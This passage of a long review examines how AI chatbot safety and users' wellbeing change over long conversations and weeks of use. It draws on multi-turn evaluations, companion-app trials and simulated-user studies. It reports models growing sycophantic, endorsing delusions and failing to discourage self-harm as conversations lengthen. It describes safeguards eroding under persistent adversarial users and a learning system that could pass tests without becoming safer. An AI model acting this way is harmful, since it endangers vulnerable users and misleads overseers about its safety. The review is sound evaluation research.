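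The second kind of failure is hard to blame on history, because a model with no history could not have recognised the danger. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warnings between conversations, work by giving the model more history. Evaluators therefore need to distinguish a model that gets worse because of earlier messages from one that fails to benefit from them.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the simulated user can respond to what the model writes, so the tests can reveal problems that emerge only during a long exchange. They grade every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last. GPT-5.5 Instant complied with the company's policies in 99.9% of replies about mental health, 96.3% of those about emotional reliance and 91.3%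 of those about self-harm.

These averages don't reveal whether safety declines during a conversation. A score of about 91% could come from a model that fails 9% of the time throughout, or from one that never fails in the first half and fails 18% of the time in the second. Publishing the scores by position in the conversation would show whether it does. The averages also make long conversations look safer than they are. If each of 20 replies independently had a 91.3% chance of complying, only 16% of conversations would contain no violation. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

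The scores are also hard to compare over time. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score was 91.3% in May but 83.9% in OpenAI's August system card. The company warns that it changes its graders and datasets and reports results for later versions of older models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It also found Astra more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to attempts to get around its safety training, including over longer exchanges.

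### The same message after a longer history

To measure the effect of conversation length, a researcher should keep the user's latest message the same and change only how much comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusions, linked to their chatbot use.

They selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. At every user message, a newer model wrote a reply, and another model judged whether the reply showed a given behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript, so the newer model never influenced what the user wrote next. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, they added earlier messages from the same conversation to the beginning of each stretch.

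With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues also estimated the effect of each additional 100 messages on broader categories:

| Category | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Behaviour linked to a relationship, such as expressing romantic feelings | About 6 points more common |
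| Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief | About 4 points more common |
| Discouraging harm | About 4 points less common |
| Sycophancy | No clear change |
| Facilitating harm | No clear change |

The estimates adjust for how often the chatbot in the transcript had already shown the same kind of behaviour, so a model's imitation of that behaviour does not fully explain them.

GPT-5.4 became worse at discouraging self-harm, but its sycophancy showed no clear change, which resembles Jain and colleagues' result for GPT-5.1. Someone who saw only these last two results might conclude that history no longer affected OpenAI's newer models, so good results on one behaviour cannot replace tests of the others.

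Newer models can also be much safer than older ones at a given conversation length and still get worse as the conversation grows. In the main test, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues still found a rise when they gave GPT-5.4 more history.

The evidence comes from 18 unusual and severe cases, and the judge agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages in the selected conversations. Conversations with GPT-5.4 might never have reached the same point, in which case the test measures how GPT-5.4 continues another model's mistakes.

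The method may also underestimate the problem in real products. When the researchers replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. They expected some drop because they had selected conversations where things had gone wrong. But the replay also lacked the original system prompts and any memory from other conversations, which could have made the original replies worse.

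### Declines under pressure and signs of greater caution

Salmani and Lewis (2026) report the steepest decline in safe replies in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. Depending on the model and subject, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

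These rates are for individual replies, so the decline isn't just due to more chances to fail. On average, about 70% of the decline had occurred by the sixth reply, so a fairly short conversation would have exposed most of the problem.

Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated the cause. As a conversation continues, its length, the user's persistence and the model's earlier replies all change together. The study also used a single automated classifier to grade every reply, covered only two harmful requests, and tested the models without the safeguards that a company can add to a product. It is evidence that a model that replies well at first may not still do so by its fiftieth reply, but its percentages are a poor guide to what a student would experience with ChatGPT or Claude.

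Models also differ from one another in how they respond to the same conversation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers gave fifteen widely used models the same 30 messages, spread over a simulated month. The fictional user starts with mildly strange experiences and gradually develops psychotic ideas. The models' replies followed four distinct trajectories, each potentially harmful in a different way. The user's messages cannot explain these differences because every model received the same ones. However, the messages become more alarming as the conversation gets longer, so a change in one model's replies could be a response to the content or the length.

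There is also evidence that some models become safer during a conversation. In a study by Nicholls and colleagues, described by the news site 404 Media, the models with better safety scores grew more cautious with a delusional user as the conversation went on. Claude and the newest GPT model in the study were the safest, while Grok and Gemini did worst. The study used only five models and a single simulated conversation, but its results contradict the idea that long conversations always weaken safeguards. A model that uses its context well should have more reason for concern at message 50 than at message 1, so a test without conversation history would underestimate its safety.

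Larger tests of newer models support some optimism. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when they should have noticed the user's distress. The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in six major models a few months earlier. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that these models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation.

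Neither group's reported results compare the same message with and without a history, so they do not measure Δ. However, the results suggest that the remaining failures increasingly involve missed context.

If history makes some replies worse and others better, the changes could partly cancel out in an average over all conversations, even though some users would still get worse replies. This cancellation might help explain why Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

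### Systems that learn during deployment

All of these experiments used models with fixed weights. Moore and colleagues could attribute a change in GPT-5.4's replies to 350 extra messages because the model was the same with and without them.

In continual learning, a system keeps adjusting its weights while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. If θ₀ stands for the weights that an evaluator tested, then

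θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + uₜ

where uₜ is the change that the system learns from its users at time t. With a conventional model, every uₜ is zero until the developer releases an update, so the evaluator's results apply to the model that people are using. With a learning system, the results describe θ₀ while people use θₜ. The evaluator has certified a model that no longer exists in the product.

The change could weaken safeguards without any attack. Suppose the coding assistant refuses a request about a security flaw, and the user replies, often truthfully, that the work is legitimate. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it may gradually learn to give way whenever someone objects. Learning new material can also make a neural network lose what it learned before, including its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

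Harmful patterns are harder to remove from a model's weights than from its memory. A developer can delete a harmful note that the system has saved about a user, and the next reply will no longer depend on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A developer could return to an earlier copy of the model, much as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but would lose everything useful that the system had learned since.

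Testing more often would only partly solve the problem. If the system learns from its tests as well as from its users, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a separate copy, but the original would keep changing during a detailed evaluation. A product that learned separately from each user would be even harder to evaluate, because each user would have a different version.

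The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several partial solutions. Developers could log what the system learns, keep its safety behaviour in a part that does not change, or retest it once it differs by a set amount from the version evaluators approved. That amount would be hard to choose because a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot. Researchers might instead monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, but methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are not yet mature.

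In January 2026, the initiative wrote that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models, and judged it to be some way off. A product can still accumulate a long history with a user without it. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities.

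## Do users change in ways a first session does not show?

A person who talks to an assistant every day can change even if the model stays the same. The student with the AI companion might grow bored with it, attached to it, or both. Developers often compare two versions of an assistant by asking people to rate each one after a single conversation. This comparison is a good guide to later use only if the difference in ratings stays roughly constant as people keep using the assistant.

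One can write that difference as

D(t) = E[Yₜ | version A] − E[Yₜ | version B]

where Yₜ is a measurement of a user after t sessions, such as a loneliness score. A first-session test estimates D(1). When researchers assign people to the versions at random, anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, whether it is the season, the routine of daily surveys or an effect that all chatbots share. To detect a shared effect, researchers need a group that uses no AI, and several of the main studies have none.

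### Setting the dose of warmth

The most detailed experiment on this question is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. They controlled it with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

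1. Language models wrote about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, and the other kept its distance.
2. The researchers used the pairs to train a vector v for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. Adding v to that layer's activations makes warmer replies more likely, and subtracting it makes colder ones more likely.
3. During each conversation, the researchers replaced the activations a with a + λv. The multiplier λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

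A system prompt can also make a model friendlier, but users can undo its effect during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through, models with persona prompts shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. Steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants in the trial probably kept getting the level of friendliness they were assigned.

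The vector also changed how sycophantic the model was. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the effects on people may therefore come from the model agreeing with them.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to a subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence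 than differences between doses.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling motivated to seek it again). The two normally go together, but in addiction a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps playing a game that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in people's responses to AI.

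Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warmer models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so the gap was roughly

D(t) ≈ 11 − 0.36(t − 1).

More than half of the narrowing in the gap between warmer and colder models came from people growing to like the colder ones more. A first-session test would have correctly ranked the warmer models higher, but it would have overstated their lead almost threefold. Companies that train models on ratings of short exchanges may therefore reward a quality that people come to value less.

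To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants every Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This score, called separation distress, rose by 1.92 points a week, while participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warmer minus colder models, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
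| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at warmer ones |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at warmer ones |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |

The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that enjoyment faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose access. On earlier Fridays, they knew the conversations would resume on Monday. The rise may be a reaction to the ending, which researchers could test by ending some people's access after one week. Distress also rose at every dose. The gap in distress between two models one unit of λ apart would widen by 0.61 points a week, or less than 2 points from the first Friday to the last.

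Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. People who said goodbye had reported far more separation distress (65.6 against 35.9), so the survey question seems to measure something real. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and on average participants were not significantly more likely to do so with the warmer models.

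The researchers also fitted trends in liking and wanting for each participant. For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. Warmer models produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Combining a warmer model with emotional conversations produced about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with combining a colder model with policy debates. The dependency classification is far from a clinical diagnosis. It uses only the direction of each trend, so a participant whose scores barely moved counts the same as one whose scores changed a lot.

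Separation distress, engagement and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking behaviour (λ = 0.5). At λ = 1, the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. An evaluator who tested only an extreme version of a model, expecting the largest effect, would have underestimated the effect of a milder one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, so a further rise would bring models closer to the peak.

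### Effects on health over a month

The warmer models improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combines measures of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks.

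The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-conversation group, the policy debaters had improved by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed personal matters had hardly changed. If that comparison is sound, a month of talking about personal problems did no harm but was less useful than debating policy. But the comparison between studies was not randomised, and the effects are so small that modest differences between the groups could affect the result.

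A month of using the warmer models raised people's stated interest in seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points, while a single conversation had no significant effect. The researchers asked the single-conversation group about this only after a month without contact, so an immediate effect could have faded by then.

### What memory adds

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study easily noticed whether the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 with the memory feature and 33.0 without it. The feature had no significant effect on how much people liked the AI or on their health, but it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

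*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, supports the same conclusion. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of earlier sessions, another received a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third received neither. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information about themselves.

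Neither trial supports the idea that memory is the main cause of attachment. But Akbulut and colleagues designed theirs to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss smaller ones. Five days is also a short time for a memory to become valuable. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models much more sycophantic. A memory feature may therefore change a model's replies considerably but users' feelings very little, and a developer who relied on user surveys could miss the change in replies.

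### Effects on life away from the chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the part of the causal trace for the student in which friends come to seem less understanding than the AI. The trial, by the lead researcher behind the proposal for interactive evaluations, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks, and it kept no memory between conversations.

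People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person with the neutral one about 56% of the time. People with the sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people. In the causal trace, this corresponds to a change in the student's perception of friends but not in their behaviour, at least within three weeks. The study compared two assistants, so it does not show that sycophantic AI is worse than no AI.

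Shorter studies in the same paper suggest that evaluators can find warning signs in a first session if they ask the right question. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. But when 500 people briefly tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who asked only which style people preferred would have chosen the one that left users less satisfied with their social lives.

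The results conflict with Kirk and colleagues' on whether people feel more understood by an AI over time. This feeling grew in the three-week trial, with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, but declined in the UK trial. The two trials used different models and questions, and half of the UK participants were debating policy. Researchers do not yet have a general rule for how this feeling develops, and a test of one system may be a poor guide to another.

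*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. On average, they became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

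Participants who chatted for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long people chatted beyond the daily minimum. People whose month was going badly may have chosen to chat more. The coefficients are also small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and 0.10 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

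For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. Adjusting for daily use can distort this comparison, because daily use was itself partly a result of the voice. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

The evidence on personal conversations is also mixed. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal conversations led to less dependence than open-ended chat. In the UK trial, emotional conversations led to 8.6 points more reliance than policy debates. Both findings can be true because the trials made different comparisons, but they make it hard to give developers a simple rule about which subjects are risky.

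### Evidence of benefit

Some studies find that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion for a week were less lonely after each conversation, on average, and their loneliness also declined gradually from day to day. The relief from each session tended to shrink, perhaps because the companion was losing its effect, or because people who began a session less lonely had less loneliness to relieve. The researchers note that participants may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring, which could explain some of the gradual decline.

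The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text an unfamiliar student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam or write one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did, but only the students who texted another person became less lonely. A mood test after the first session would have found the chatbot's benefit but wrongly suggested that it would extend to loneliness.

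The researchers stress that Sam did no apparent harm. They add that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person. None of the trials described here tested this directly, and developers should not assume that an average from students or the general public applies to isolated people.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a larger influence on their social lives. But the measure counts helpful and harmful influence alike, and the researchers did not assign how humanlike people found the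 chatbot, so the link may not be causal.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a four-week follow-up, which challenges the idea that AI companions are especially addictive. People who join a study to earn money may not be the people most likely to form an attachment, but the follow-up measured what they did once nobody was paying them.

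Benefits might also depend on continued use. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 102 people who already used role-play companions, which play a fictional character or invented partner. Participants talked to characters on a platform the researchers modelled on Character.AI for seven days, then stopped for the next seven. They reported their mood with emojis during sessions and completed a standard depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

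The researchers sorted participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

| Group | People | Depression score during use | Depression score after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | No clear change | Largely unchanged |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | No clear change | Largely unchanged |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | Fell | Reported to rise again |
| High on all three | 23 | Fell | No significant change reported |

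Mood tended to improve within sessions in every group, though not significantly in the anxious one. Deng and colleagues interpret the later rise in the mildly distressed group as a rebound that short-term relief had masked. This would be an important warning about first-session tests, but the evidence is weak. It comes from ten people, and the published statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports Z = 1.05 and p = 0.040, but that Z corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29.

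The improvement during use is also uncertain because the study had no comparison group. People who score high on a depression questionnaire often score lower the next time, with or without treatment, because they happened to first answer it at a bad moment.

In one of the study's clearer trends, the share of exchanges that an automated filter flagged for harassment fell from about 8.0% on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and the share flagged for violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. Much of the flagged content may have been harmless role-play, since the healthy group had the highest share of flagged exchanges. In this study, a first-day test would have overestimated how often the filter would flag later conversations.

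### Following users for longer

People's experience with one chatbot can affect how they respond to the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week.

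An evaluator who recruits experienced companion users may therefore need several sessions to learn how they will treat a new system. The study included only people with companions, so it is unclear whether newcomers would develop similar views. Participants also answered similar questions about both chatbots, which could have made their answers more alike.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbots more intensively at first later disclosed more and used them more for companionship, whatever their reason for starting.

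Continued use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The link was weak, with each additional standard deviation in intensity of use corresponding to about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being through reduced in-person time. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the later measures of chatbot use and well-being, so the data cannot show whether people saw less of others because of the chatbot or turned to it because they were already seeing less of them.

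Another problem is that 63% of participants did not return. Most of them had left the recruitment platform, and people who had used Character.AI most intensively or had felt best at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but this cannot show what happened to the missing users.

Researchers can get some evidence of which change causes the other by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking which comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) did this with more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Participants answered four surveys over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

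Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the questionnaire. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The researchers advise caution because the analysis was exploratory. Even if loneliness clearly followed chatbot use, something else could explain both, such as a breakup that led someone first to a chatbot and then into loneliness.

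### Whom and what the studies miss

Randomised trials handle reverse causation better than other studies do, but they usually test mild and artificial use. Researchers pay people to return each day and often choose what they talk about. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. By contrast, Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words in about a month. Payment also makes attendance a poor measure of whether people want to return, since they may come back for the money. What participants do after the payments stop, as in the Replika follow-up, is better evidence.

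Most of the outcomes are answers to questionnaires. People may misjudge how much they rely on an assistant, or give the answer they think researchers expect. Questionnaires are reasonable for measuring loneliness, which is a feeling, but less reliable for measuring time spent with friends or how often someone follows advice. Researchers could check those answers against diaries or usage logs, though participants would lose some privacy.

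The trials also report averages, which can hide serious harm to a minority. The lower bound of the UK trial's interval for emotional health was −0.05, which is compatible with 5% of users getting worse by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed. Kirk and colleagues' trial is good evidence that warm models do not make the typical adult much worse in a month, but it provides little evidence about the people clinicians worry about most.

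Studying subgroups directly requires many more participants. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each condition to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. To detect the same difference within a group that makes up 5% of the population, a trial recruiting at random would need about 7,600 people in each condition. Researchers could deliberately recruit vulnerable people instead, but the trial might harm them. Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental-health conditions for this reason, and their groups still had only 10 and 12 people.

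The systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 and published the results in December. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models. Character.AI may have changed its models or safeguards during the year between Zhang and colleagues' two surveys, and the researchers had no way to tell.

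Developers could partly address this by scoring a new model for relationship-seeking and using the dose curve from the steering experiment to predict how people will respond. The prediction assumes that two models with the same score affect people in the same way. That may not hold, because Llama 3.1 is far smaller than the leading models, and the same score could come from jokes in one model and declarations of affection in another. Developers could check the assumption by running a shorter version of the trial on a few current models with different scores.

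## Can simulated users replace weeks of real use?

To learn how three months with an AI companion would go for the student, a developer could have a language model play the student. A simulated user can complete months of conversation in hours, so the test can finish before release, and no real person is exposed to harm. An evaluator can use the same simulated student to test every new model, or run the test twice and switch off the companion's memory the second time.

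### Thirty days in Theater-Stage-Judge

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated month-long relationships using a framework called Theater-Stage-Judge. The simulated users were aged 3 to 6, 7 to 13, 14 to 18 or 19 to 29. The researchers defined six risks for each age group, 24 in total, such as a companion weakening a young adult's independence. Each risk had three personas, with high, moderate or low psychological vulnerability. Six models played the companion, giving 24 × 3 × 6 = 432 trials of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days.

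A trial works as follows:

1. Theater, the part that generates scenes, writes three possible events for the day. It draws on templates, some of ordinary life and some designed to bring out the risk. A simulated decision process picks one event, partly from the user's current emotions and partly at random.
2. A language model turns the user's psychological state into an inner monologue. A second model, the actor, reads the monologue and talks to the companion for up to seven turns. Both actor and companion receive the three most relevant memories of earlier days.
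3. Stage, the part that simulates the user's psychology, updates the state at the end of the day. The state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety. A component called the director reads the conversation and changes each number by at most 0.2.
4. Judge, which runs on GPT-4.1, later scores each day's conversation from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a day scores 0 or 1, Judge looks for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off those days.

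The daily update is

sₜ₊₁ = clip(sₜ + Δ, 0, 1), with |Δ| ≤ 0.2

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a child's separation anxiety stands at 0.5 and the director decides that Tuesday's conversation made the child more clingy. The number might rise to 0.7, and on Wednesday the actor would play a more anxious child. The companion's replies can therefore change the user it meets the next day, which a fixed script does not allow.

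On average over the month, the companions handled explicit safety rules well. They did worst with young adults, averaging 1.92 for promoting independence and 2.06 for encouraging real-world relationships. Shen and colleagues also claim that short tests systematically underestimate the risks and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns.

### A curve that falls when nothing gets worse

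The claim about time depends on one measure. For each day t, Shen and colleagues calculate

Rₜ = share of trials in which (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t ≥ s₁

where s now stands for the daily safety score. Rₜ is the share of trials whose average score so far is at least as high as the first day's score. It is 100% on day 1 by definition. By day 30 it had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o, which the researchers take as a sign that initially safe behaviour may not last.

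The same curve can fall when nothing deteriorates. Suppose a companion's daily scores are independent of one another, and every day it scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. In the 40% of trials that start with a 3, the average can never drop below 3, so these trials always count as maintained. The other 60% start with a 4 and drop out permanently the first time the companion scores a 3. The share is therefore

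Rₜ = 0.4 + 0.6ᵗ.

A second imaginary companion varies more. It scores 4, 3 or 2 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its average is 3.0, close to the average of the six real models.

| Day | Scores of 4 or 3 (average 3.6) | Scores of 4, 3 or 2 (average 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 76% | 69% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% |
| 20 | 40% | 53% |
| 30 | 40% | 53% |

The six real models averaged about 48% on day 20 and 47% on day 30, between the figures for the two imaginary companions that never change. A falling curve is therefore not enough to show that safety declined. When a trial begins with an unusually good day, later days are likely to be worse, and the measure counts that as lost safety.

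The real companions may still have deteriorated. The article reports 30-day averages and curves of Rₜ, but it doesn't report daily average scores or include a control in which nothing changes. Either would help settle the question. The researchers could also shuffle the days within each trial and recalculate the curve. If the shuffled curve looked like the published one, the fall would not depend on the order of the days and so would not be evidence of decline. A stricter control would replay the same scenes but erase the memories and reset the psychological state every night. Any difference from the original run would then come from the accumulated history, not from harder scenes later in the month.

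The measure can also make a safer companion look less stable. In the table, the companion with the higher average ends with the lower share because it starts with the top score and can only go down. This may be why GPT-5 had the highest average safety of the six models but the second-lowest share on day 30, at 43.1%.

The 20-day estimate has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues chose it because the average curve falls by only another 1.39 points after day 20. But adding one more score to an average of 20 barely changes it, so the curve would flatten even if the companion never changed. Twenty separate first days might give an equally stable average. The estimate therefore reflects how long the average takes to settle and doesn't establish how long a risk takes to develop.

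Comparisons between age groups are also uncertain, because some of the apparent differences could come from the models that simulated the users. The researchers conclude that long tests matter most for adolescents, but Llama 4 Maverick simulated every adolescent, while Qwen-Max simulated the children aged 7 to 13 and GPT-4o simulated the other two groups.

### Simulations of single conversations

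Other researchers have simulated shorter periods with more realism or control. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the live Replika app, including whatever memory, instructions and filters its makers had added. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine personas. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and one was an incel, a member of a misogynistic online subculture. Each persona first had 40 introductory exchanges with Replika, because companion apps often behave differently on new accounts. The risky scenarios came next and lasted about 15 turns each.

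The study collected 1,674 exchanges, each a message and a reply, and classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, though the paper's breakdown by persona adds up to about 14%. Replika supported or echoed the persona in 91% of its replies. When the persona had just stated a risky intention, 72% of these supportive replies were harmful. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 47% of its replies were harmful when a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people. The scenario figures come from few replies, however. The 47% appears to be 15 of 32 replies, from one conversation with each of two personas.

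A clinical psychologist reviewed the persona descriptions, and a second program rejected out-of-character messages. The researchers also had the simulator fill in standard questionnaires, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. They acknowledge that the questionnaires are only a sanity check. A model told to play someone with severe depression should be able to answer a depression questionnaire that way, but this doesn't show that it talks to a companion as a depressed person would.

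Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) put more pressure on the companion in *CompanionSafe*. They wrote 1,300 situations covering 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. In each, the simulated user was told which harm to provoke, but the companion was not told that it was in a test. Across ten models, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.80% with one turn to 28.14% with seven.

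Some of this rise is unavoidable, because seven replies give a companion seven chances to fail. If every reply had the same 4.6% chance of being the first unsafe one, then

1 − (1 − 0.046)⁷ ≈ 28%

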